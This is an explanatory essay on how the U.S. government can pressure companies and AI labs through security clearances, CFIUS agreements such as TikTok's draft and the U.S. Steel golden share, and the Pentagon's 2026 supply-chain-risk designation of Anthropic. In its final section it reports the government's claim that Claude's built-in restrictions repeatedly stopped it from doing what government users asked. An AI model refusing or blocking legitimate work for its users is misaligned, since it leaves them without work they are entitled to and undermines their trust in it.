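*Egan* was formally about one board's powers under a statute, but lower courts have applied its reasoning to their own review of clearance decisions. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that judges generally can't hear even constitutional challenges to the merits of a clearance decision, because they have no workable standard for judging one, at least until Congress supplies it. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, upheld the dismissal of a suit by a former Homeland Security employee who said that officials had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026), the judges treated *Egan* as a limit on what courts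 may review but not on their jurisdiction, a technical correction that didn't change the outcome.

The legal challenges that courts allow are mostly about how clearance decisions are made. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit let federal employees argue that some questions in the clearance process violated their privacy and their right not to incriminate themselves. In 2012 it allowed a discrimination claim alleging that a colleague had knowingly given security officials false information. In 2017 a judge on the same court, writing only for himself, suggested that a policy of treating Muslims or naturalized citizens differently could also be challenged. That would matter to AI labs, which employ many naturalized citizens.

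An employee can challenge a rule, a procedure or a lie, but will usually lose by arguing that a properly conducted review reached the wrong answer. This is a problem because an official with a bad motive can conduct a review that looks proper.

### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

On April 9, 2025, President Trump suspended security clearances across the cybersecurity company SentinelOne because of its association with Chris Krebs, its chief intelligence and public policy officer. Krebs had led the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until Trump fired him in November 2020 for publicly defending the security of that month's election. The president's memorandum revoked Krebs's own clearance and ordered an investigation of his time in government. It also suspended the clearances of people at other organizations associated with him. All the suspensions were to last until officials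 had reviewed whether the clearances were in the national interest. A second memorandum that day suspended clearances at the University of Pennsylvania, pending the same kind of review, because of its association with another former official, Miles Taylor.

SentinelOne said that fewer than 10 of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. It promised to cooperate with the review. Reuters asked more than 30 large cybersecurity companies for comment, and almost none commented. Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum, saying that he wanted to fight the matter himself and that it wasn't the company's fight. The Department of Homeland Security later confirmed that he was under investigation.

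SentinelOne kept its business but lost a senior executive within days. Krebs said the decision to leave was his own, and nothing public shows that the company pushed him out. But the president had made Krebs's presence a problem for his colleagues, although the memorandum didn't accuse them of mishandling secrets. The clearances mattered little to SentinelOne's revenue. The company, like those that wouldn't comment, probably worried more about losing government customers or drawing further attention from the president.

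### The law firms and Mark Zaid

Lawyers fought back harder than the cybersecurity industry did. In March and April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of everyone at five law firms whose clients, cases or former colleagues he disliked. The orders also restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Four of the firms (Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey) sued, and four different judges struck down the orders. The fifth, Paul Weiss, agreed to provide $40 million in legal services, and the administration withdrew its order, according to *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium piece. Nine firms settled, offering a combined total of nearly $1 billion in free work, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting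 Law Firms*.

The settlements are the clearest recent example of the government getting something unrelated to security after threatening clearances. But nobody can say how much the clearances contributed, because the orders also made many other threats, and the risk of its clients losing federal contracts was reason enough for a firm to settle.

Mark Zaid's case shows the effect of losing a clearance more clearly, because he lost only his access to secrets. He represents intelligence officers and other government employees, including the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and had held a clearance for more than two decades. In February 2025 he sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. On March 22 the president ordered agencies to revoke his clearance and those of 14 other people (Cappelletti, 2025, *Judge blocks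 Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*). Agencies complied without following any of the usual steps. One then refused to let Zaid see a complaint he had helped his client file.

Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation in December 2025. He accepted that he couldn't review an individual judgment about whether Zaid was trustworthy, but found that nobody had made one. The president's memorandum never mentioned national security and cited only the "national interest", a much vaguer idea. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Zaid would probably succeed on three constitutional claims:

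- Retaliation for speech: the judge found that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the only reason for the revocation.
- Due process: Zaid had lost much of his career and his reputation without a hearing. Losing a clearance wouldn't normally damage a reputation enough to support this claim, but the president had called him a "sleazeball" and suggested that he had committed treason.
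- The right to counsel: the revocation kept Zaid's clients from using the lawyer they had chosen.

An AI researcher could bring the first two claims but not the third. The due process claim would also be weaker if officials revoked the clearance quietly, as they normally do.

The order reinstating Mark Zaid's clearance was a limited victory. It took effect on January 13, 2026, almost ten months after the president's memorandum, and Zaid had turned away many clients by then. It also lets agencies revoke his clearance again through the ordinary process, for reasons independent of the memorandum. *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government said it would obey the order but left open the possibility of another revocation.

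On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department asked to drop its appeals against the four firms, then changed its mind, and the D.C. Circuit let it continue. Three judges heard the firms' cases and Zaid's on May 14. The government's lawyer argued that courts can't review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason. When pressed, he said this included revocations based on race or religion and even one for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*.

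The government made a less extreme and more persuasive case in its written argument in the Zaid appeal. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*, it argued that judges lack standards for assessing trustworthiness, and that calling a complaint constitutional doesn't give them any. If that label were enough to get a judge to review the decision, almost anyone who lost a clearance could allege a bad motive and ask for a review, perhaps of intelligence that the government couldn't safely disclose.

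Paul Clement, the firms' lawyer, replied that *Lee* concerned a decision about one person, while these orders covered entire firms. He pointed out that on February 12, 2025, the government had cleared one Perkins Coie lawyer after an exhaustive individual review, as The Texas Lawbook reported. Less than a month later, the president suspended that clearance along with all the others. The government is unlikely to have weighed the 13 guidelines again for each lawyer in that time.

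The clearance provisions may still be the part of the orders most likely to survive. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* quotes a lawyer who thought they gave the government one of its best chances of success. It also reports that Judge Neomi Rao, the panel's only Trump appointee, questioned whether precedent let the court decide the issue. ABA Journal's *Appeals court shows some skepticism of Trump’s effort to punish law firms* reports that the Justice Department has signaled it would accept a partial victory. The panel gave no date for a ruling. Zaid's case was still awaiting a decision in late June 2026, according to *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), a page on the appeal from the Knight Institute, a free speech group that supports him.

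### What a lab could lose

A lab could probably survive a mass suspension like SentinelOne's. It would lose its classified briefings and contracts for a while, but could still train and sell models. It would have a reasonable chance of winning in court if the D.C. Circuit upholds the rulings so far. If that court sides with the government, Congress would become the main check on such suspensions in Washington, where many of these cases are heard.

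A quieter action against one important person is more worrying. Suppose a lab's head of cyber testing publicly opposes a military use of its models, and officials then open a review of her relatives in China. Foreign influence is a legitimate ground for review, and many AI researchers have family abroad. If the agency gave her written reasons and a hearing, she would struggle to get a judge to consider whether her opinions were the real cause. Even if she won inside the agency after ten months, that would be a long time to be away from AI work. Her colleagues might keep their own opinions to themselves.

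The government, too, can lose expertise when it revokes clearances. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials whom she accused of politicizing intelligence. According to press reports, they included Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief data scientist and one of its senior experts on AI.

How much this power matters depends on which work requires a clearance. At present, a lab can confine cleared work to a small group and train more than one person for each role. Proposals to give AI cryptography researchers clearances would make this harder, because a researcher who lost a clearance could be shut out of the whole subject. Clearances would then affect research direction as well as staffing. Even so, they affect fewer people than the June 2026 export control order, which stopped foreign staff from using their employer's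 models.

The political cases are a tiny share of the total. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that about 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in October 2019. Disputes are typically about unpaid debts, drugs or foreign relatives, and career staff decide them under published criteria. Contractors' employees can take a dispute to an administrative judge, and some win.

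Vetting also addresses a real danger of spying by insiders. Glenn Shriver, an American who had taken $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers, applied to join the CIA and lied about the payments during its screening. He never got the job and went to prison in 2011. AI labs face the same kind of threat. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. Clearance checks can fail badly, as when the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow, but a lab that does no vetting is easier to spy on.

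A lab could get some of this protection by screening its own staff, although it can't search intelligence files. If it relies on the government for screening, it has good reason to ask for written grounds and a quick hearing whenever officials suspend someone. These safeguards would make it harder for a lower-ranking official to invent a security concern, though they wouldn't stop a determined president.

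## The TikTok and U.S. Steel national security agreements

When a foreign investor buys into a company, CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, can allow the deal on the condition that the company accepts government controls on its managers, premises and products. This applies even to companies that do no classified work and so need no clearances. TikTok offered the government broad powers over its app in 2022, but officials turned the offer down. U.S. Steel accepted a government veto over many of its business decisions in 2025, and within three months the White House kept a plant running by threatening to use it.

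### How CFIUS attaches conditions

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, which works under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act. Filing is usually voluntary, although the law requires it for some investments in sensitive businesses. Companies file voluntarily because clearance generally protects a deal from later review, while an unfiled deal can be reviewed at any time. The committee has 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation. If it finds a risk that the companies could reduce, its member agencies negotiate a national security agreement with them or impose conditions. If that fails, the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal.

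By law, an agreement must resolve the security concern, and officials must be able to monitor compliance. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review commentary, explains that companies have little room to fight the terms in court. Judges can't review the president's finding that a deal threatens national security, and they can review an agreement's terms only against a concern that the executive branch has defined. Companies do have some procedural rights, such as the right to see the unclassified evidence against them, which an appeals court recognized in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014).

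### What TikTok offered in 2022

ByteDance, a Beijing company, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok without filing with CFIUS. The committee opened a review in 2019, and TikTok began negotiating with the government that year, according to *Project Texas* (Perault and Sacks, 2023). President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the American business in 2020, but officials didn't enforce the order, and the talks continued under President Biden.

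By August 2022 the two sides had a draft of about 90 pages. TikTok would put its American user data and content moderation into a separate subsidiary, with its own managers and heavy outside supervision. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from TikTok's later court filings, a draft that Forbes obtained and a copy of the company's proposal that Sun Journal described. The government would have gained these powers:

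- Directors: federal officials would pick the board of the US operation.
- Hiring: agencies could veto any executive chosen to lead the data security subsidiary, according to ETCentric's *Plans for TikTok Containment Would Give Feds Broad Power*, which summarizes the Forbes draft. In Sun Journal's account, the veto covered every new hire.
- Facilities and records: the Justice and Defense departments could examine US premises, records, equipment and servers with little or no notice.
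- Source code: TikTok would pay an American defense contractor, the software company Oracle, to monitor its code. The draft also provided for a separate code inspector.
- Content policies: agencies could block changes to the app's US terms of service, moderation rules and privacy policy.
- Audits: several outside auditors would check the company's compliance, at TikTok's expense, as Gizmodo reported.
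- Shutdown: the government could order TikTok to suspend the app in the United States.

A security committee of executives would also have made some decisions without telling ByteDance. Its members would have owed their first duty to national security, as the executive branch defined it, and their second to making money for the company. Ama Adams (2023), a CFIUS specialist at the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the inspections and the outside monitor somewhat typical, but said she had never seen language that went so far in setting up a structure with "allegiance to the United States".

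Most of these powers had a clear security reason. A government worried about Chinese access to Americans' data needs to know who runs the servers and what the code does. The veto over content policies is harder to defend on security grounds. It would have let officials stop TikTok from relaxing a rule on, say, criticism of the military, even if no data were at risk. Because officials could also have chosen the directors and switched off the app, they might not have needed to use the veto often.

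### Why officials refused, and how the courts responded

According to TikTok's lawsuit, as reported by Fortune (2024), Treasury official Paul Rosen told the company that senior Biden administration officials considered the draft insufficient even with these powers. He said any solution would have to include a sale by ByteDance and the removal of the source code from China. Some members of Congress had already complained, in a letter published by the House Armed Services Committee, that the draft seemed to leave the recommendation algorithm in ByteDance's hands.

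In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell TikTok. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop carrying the app. ByteDance sued, arguing among other things that the draft national security agreement would have met the government's concerns with less harm to free speech.

The government responded that it couldn't monitor the agreement. The Justice Department told the court that TikTok's source code ran to about two billion lines and changed constantly, and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review it. Some data about American users would still have gone to China. Officials didn't trust ByteDance to comply and doubted that they would notice violations, so a shutdown switch would have been of little use to them.

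The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on December 6, 2024. The court assumed that the strictest constitutional test applied and still accepted the government's judgment about the draft agreement, because officials had negotiated over it for years and predictions about national security deserve deference. It also pointed out that the agreement would have involved the government in the daily operations of a major communications platform, which would raise First Amendment questions of its own that a sale would avoid.

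The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, and no justice dissented. It used a less demanding test that didn't require the government to choose the least restrictive option, and it relied on the danger that China would collect data on some 170 million American users. The justices, too, declined to second-guess officials who thought weaker measures would fail.

The courts decided that the government could refuse TikTok's offer, but they did not need to decide whether it could lawfully have accepted. The D.C. Circuit's comment suggests that a veto over moderation rules could have been challenged in court. TikTok would have been unlikely to sue over a veto it had agreed to, so users or employees might have had to bring the case.

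### The joint venture of 2026

Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law after returning to office, and in September 2025 he approved a plan for a new American company. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, leaving ByteDance with a 19.9 percent stake, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). The private equity firm Silver Lake, Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, each hold 15 percent. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own nearly a third. Most of the board's seven directors are American.

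The joint venture is responsible for protecting American users' data, checking the app's code and moderating content. It also has to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data, which it keeps in Oracle's cloud. An internal memo that Axios obtained (*Scoop*, 2025) names Oracle, which partly owns the venture, as the "trusted security partner" that audits the venture's compliance with a set of "National Security Terms".

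The companies have announced these terms only in outline, so outsiders can't compare them closely with the 2022 draft. White House officials said in September 2025 that the government would take neither a board seat nor a golden share, a special share that carries a veto over certain decisions. On paper, the government gave up most of the direct control that TikTok had once offered. Private American owners got the final say over moderation, and one of them, Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, is a political ally of the president. Michigan Public (2025) quoted a worry that the American app might hide speech that the global version allows. The owners haven't shown that they would do this at an official's request, but officials would no longer need a formal veto to ask them for favors.

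### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. It offered 40 percent more per share than the market price and nearly 60 percent more than an earlier bid from an American competitor. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale, and so did Biden and Trump, who were then running against each other for president. CFIUS found a security risk but couldn't agree on how to deal with it. Biden blocked the deal on January 3, 2025.

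Trump ordered a new review that April and changed his mind about the deal. In his June 13 order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, he affirmed Biden's finding that the purchase might harm national security, but said an agreement could reduce the risk enough to let it proceed. The purchase remains prohibited unless the companies sign the agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter". A serious breach could therefore put the merger back in doubt. A clause in the 2006 Alcatel-Lucent agreement similarly let officials reopen that deal.

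Under the agreement, U.S. Steel's chief executive, other key managers and most of its directors must be American citizens. Three independent directors form a security committee that reports to both the government and the board. The company must keep enough capacity in the United States to meet demand there, and Nippon Steel can't interfere when U.S. Steel brings trade cases against foreign competitors. The agreement itself is confidential, so these terms come from the companies' own summary, as described in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister et al., 2025).

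The golden share pays no dividend, and the government can't sell it. It carries the right to appoint one director and a veto over ten kinds of decision, which U.S. Steel had to write into its corporate charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, a hostile commentary, reprints the full list. Without written consent, U.S. Steel may not:

1. change its charter, except as the national security agreement allows;
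2. change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate outside the United States;
3. reduce, waive or delay its promised investments, provided that it gets the necessary permits quickly;
4. close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 18, 2027, or any other production site before June 18, 2035, apart from temporary idling and events beyond its control;
5. ignore the recommendations of the Treasury and Commerce departments on trade cases;
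6. make a major acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
7. let its average spot price over any six months fall below 85 percent of a published market index;
8. take direct financial aid from the Japanese government, apart from research aid in Japan and loans on commercial terms from public lenders;
9. cut employees' base salaries before June 18, 2030;
10. make major changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States, unless the changes benefit the company or its customers.

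The companies' summary also mentioned a veto over moving production or jobs abroad, which the charter doesn't list separately. The promised investments total $10.8 billion by 2028, and Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) breaks them down by site, from $3.1 billion for a plant in Indiana to $500 million for one in Alabama.

The charter gives the veto to Trump by name, or to someone he designates, while he is president. Under other presidents, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold it. A White House official said that later presidents could also take it over, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). Trump told reporters that the share gave whoever was president "total control", an exaggeration since the veto covers only ten listed items. The union's president, David McCall, called it a startling degree of personal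 power over a corporation. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to work on CFIUS reviews, thought naming Trump was arguably for show, because both departments answer to the president anyway.

Former officials gave mixed assessments of how new the arrangement was. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment section, told S&P Global (2025) that he knew of no earlier case in which a company had issued stock to the government or promised capital spending as a condition of CFIUS approval. But he also thought the golden share served much the same purpose as ordinary agreements, which often restrict hiring, keep operations in the country and require a government-approved director on the board.

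Some of the terms are more closely linked to security than others. Biden's stated concern was that a foreign owner might weaken American steel production and supply chains. The vetoes over closing plants and cutting investment address that concern directly, and the limit on Japanese state aid addresses foreign influence. The company's name has a much less obvious connection to national defense. The salary guarantee protects workers, and the price floor mainly protects U.S. Steel's competitors. Critics reject even Biden's original concern. Trade expert Scott Lincicome, quoted by Techdirt, says the military needs very little American steel and buys none of it from U.S. Steel.

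### Granite City and later uses

In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told its roughly 800 workers at Granite City that the plant would stop processing steel slabs. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the company's chief executive and told him that Trump would use his veto. The company reversed its decision within about two weeks of announcing it.

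The Harvard Law Review commentary describes this as an exercise of the veto. The White House more carefully said that the administration had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Transport Topics. The difference matters because the charter allows temporary idling, and U.S. Steel could have argued that it was moving work between plants without closing or idling anything. Nippon Steel's president, Tadashi Imai, said afterward that his company and Washington differed slightly over the authority of the golden share (*Nippon Steel sees small gap with Washington*). Three months earlier, the company's chief executive had said that the share wouldn't block any action that management thought appropriate (*Nippon Steel unfazed by US golden share*, Business Day, 2025). A phone call settled the matter, and the company never tested its reading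 of the charter.

It is unclear whether this was leverage. Keeping a steel plant open fits the agreement's stated security purpose, but the company had just judged the plant no longer worth running, and the local member of Congress celebrated a victory for steelworkers and their community. Jobs and steelmaking capacity overlap so much that the government could pursue one in the name of the other. In December 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City, citing customer demand, which suggests that the intervention may have cost the company less than it had expected.

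The White House then made the arrangement more routine. In his November 20 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the veto to William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce Department official, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the same department, as the government's director. Both keep their roles as long as they work for the government, unless the president decides otherwise. The company now has named officials to consult, but they are the president's political subordinates, whereas the outside directors of a foreign-owned defense contractor must act independently.

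The golden share also affected contract talks between U.S. Steel and its union in 2026. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) quotes the law professor Alvin Velazquez as saying that the union started with job protections it would normally have had to bargain for. Other observers thought the company might resist higher wages because the government could stop it from saving money elsewhere. The share doesn't prevent U.S. Steel from moving work to non-union plants inside the country, which had been one of the union's main fears. At the start of September the two sides extended the old contract for thirty days. A competitor, Cleveland-Cliffs, was negotiating with the same union and faced pressure to match whatever U.S. Steel agreed to, although it had never signed an agreement with CFIUS.

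### The argument from consent

U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel agreed to the government's conditions when the alternative was a prohibition that Biden had already ordered. According to *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his ‘golden share’?* (Bauerle Danzman, 2025), the breakthrough came only after the companies accepted the vetoes. TikTok offered its terms to avoid a forced sale. The government can still say that nobody forced these companies to agree. U.S. Steel's shareholders wanted Nippon Steel's money, Nippon Steel wanted the company, and both could have avoided every condition by abandoning the deal. The Harvard Law Review commentary also notes that a veto can be gentler than a fixed ban, since the company can try to talk officials out of using it.

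This is a good defense of the U.S. Steel agreement, because two large companies with good lawyers made a bargain that both preferred to no deal, and the buyer said it could accept the result. The defense is weaker when the government creates the problem it offers to solve. Because no court can review the finding of a security threat, a president could use a doubtful finding to extract concessions, and the company would still have formally consented. The concessions can also harm people who had no part in the bargain. Steel buyers pay more under a price floor, and TikTok's users would have been affected if officials had blocked a change to the moderation rules.

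A company also consents only to what it knows it is accepting. When Nippon Steel signed, it knew the dates for Granite City but could only guess how the government would interpret the exceptions. The golden share has no end date, which is hard to reconcile with a 2025 White House policy against open-ended agreements.

American politicians have long objected to the golden shares that Beijing holds in Chinese technology companies, including one in a ByteDance subsidiary. Senator Lindsey Graham had promised a bill to remove companies with such shares from American stock exchanges. The American version is more public and depends on a statute, and companies can challenge it in court. But like the Chinese shares, it lets officials influence a private business without running it or paying for it.

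### What would apply to an American AI company

CFIUS can review only deals that involve a foreign party, so it has no power over a lab with only American investors. Few frontier labs are in that position. OpenAI, for instance, has taken money from MGX and Japan's SoftBank. A foreign investor's minority stake in a sensitive technology business normally falls under the committee's authority only if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in important decisions. A lab can avoid most of this oversight by selling foreign funds a purely passive stake.

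Timing also makes a large difference. A lab that files before it takes an investor's money can refuse the government's conditions and look for another investor. ByteDance had owned Musical.ly for two years when the review began, and by then its only options were an agreement or a sale. A lab that skips a filing to save a few months gives a later administration the same leverage.

These terms would be easy to apply to AI labs. Under an agreement like TikTok's draft, officials could approve a lab's head of security, inspect its computing clusters without warning, block changes to the rules on what its AI model may discuss, and suspend the model. With a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel, the government could stop a lab from closing a data center or cutting its spending on chips. Neither agreement directed a company's research, but requiring an AI lab to make scheduled investments would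 come close, because the computing power a lab buys largely determines which models it can train.

Officials have also bargained this way without a foreign buyer, since they only need to control something the company badly wants. In 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licenses, and Intel gave up a stake of about 10 percent in exchange for federal funding, most of which the government had already promised it. *The Commerce Department Asked for a 51 Percent Controlling Stake* (Bolt, November 2026) reported that the department had sought a majority share in Pure Lithium, also an American company.

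An American lab would still be in a better legal position than U.S. Steel was. Outside Section 721, the government couldn't rely on an unreviewable finding, and the lab could ask a court whether any law authorized the condition. The Harvard Law Review commentary finds no constitutional right at stake in the golden share, since making steel isn't speech. But a lab could raise a free speech claim against a condition on what its model may tell users, although courts have yet to settle how far the First Amendment protects a model's output.

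Monitoring an American AI lab would be easier in some ways than monitoring TikTok. Officials distrusted ByteDance because Chinese law could compel it to cooperate with Beijing in secret, and an American lab isn't subject to that law. An inspector could check who had access to the model weights and whether anyone had copied them. But officials would have more trouble verifying how a model would behave than Oracle had with TikTok's code, because a frontier model consists of numbers that even its developers can't fully interpret.

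## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in response to the company's refusal to let the military use its model Claude for every lawful purpose. The designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its systems and from work that contractors do for the agency. The Pentagon argued that it couldn't inspect a frontier model well enough to rely on it without trusting the company that made it, and that it no longer trusted Anthropic. Two courts have reviewed Hegseth's decision under different laws and reached opposite results.

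The Pentagon's leverage over Anthropic came from procurement. The Pentagon wasn't helping to protect the company from spies, so it had no such help to withdraw. The dispute is therefore good evidence of the risks a lab takes on by working closely with the military, but weak evidence of what officials would demand in return for security help.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the August 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which includes a detailed history. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance.

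Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic could enforce the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans only through the contract. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model that the military was already running.

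In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

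Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what a government could learn about people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

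For three months Amodei exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Their emails stayed polite, but the public argument was harsher. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying the department wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

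Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, and other agencies.

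Hegseth also raised the possibility that the department would use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 act contains the foreign investment rules that CFIUS applies, but it is better known for letting the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. Hegseth never used it against Anthropic, so no court has ruled on whether it could force a lab to give up its terms of use.

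The Pentagon's two threats seem to contradict each other. The threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to keep using, while the threat to force the company to supply Claude implied that the military needed it. A military planner could believe both, because an unreliable supplier does more harm to a force that depends heavily on its product. But a department that really expected Anthropic to sabotage its model would have had little reason to force the company to supply it.

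### From social media posts to formal findings

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, saying the company couldn't "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help.

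A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in a post of his own. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to run its payroll.

The formal justification came afterward. Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed his findings on March 3. On March 4 Anthropic received two notices, each under a different statute. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here." Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and ordered it to write the exclusion into its contracts with defense companies.

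Civilian agencies were already acting on the president's post. The Treasury, the State Department and others stopped using Claude, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but a court order in late March limited the damage before anyone could test the estimate.

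### What the two statutes allow

Congress wrote both laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code comes from a 2010 measure on the Pentagon's most sensitive systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the name the Pentagon now prefers, sets out the newer law's requirements.

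| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Intended effect | To spy on the system or to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" it | To spy on the product or to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use |
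| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Other steps | Consult procurement officials and notify Congress; Pentagon rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
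| Court | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld, September 25, 2026 |

The most important difference between the two laws is that the older one refers to "an adversary" and the newer one to "any person". In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions for the older law described a threat from foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements". Anthropic is an American company that the Pentagon had cleared for classified work, so it was much easier to fit under the newer law.

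Both statutes let officials bar a supplier from certain government contracts and subcontracts, but neither lets the defense secretary forbid a contractor to use Claude in parts of its business unrelated to government work.

### The government's argument

The Pentagon argues that the government should decide how the military fights. The president answers to voters, and Congress and the courts can limit what the military does, but Amodei is not accountable in these ways. If the laws on surveillance or autonomous weapons are too weak, Congress can change them, and a contractor has no special right to write stricter ones. The Pentagon has said that it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By this account, the department had no plan for either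 use Anthropic had ruled out, but objected to needing a supplier's permission.

The practical argument is about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it supplies something the military can't do without but keeps control over lawful uses of it. Thayer's employer, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the administration, and Thayer filed a brief on the government's side. Still, a commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work, and some emergencies would leave no time to call the vendor. Michael told the California court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits.

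The government also cited problems that had already occurred. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The opinion also says that a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

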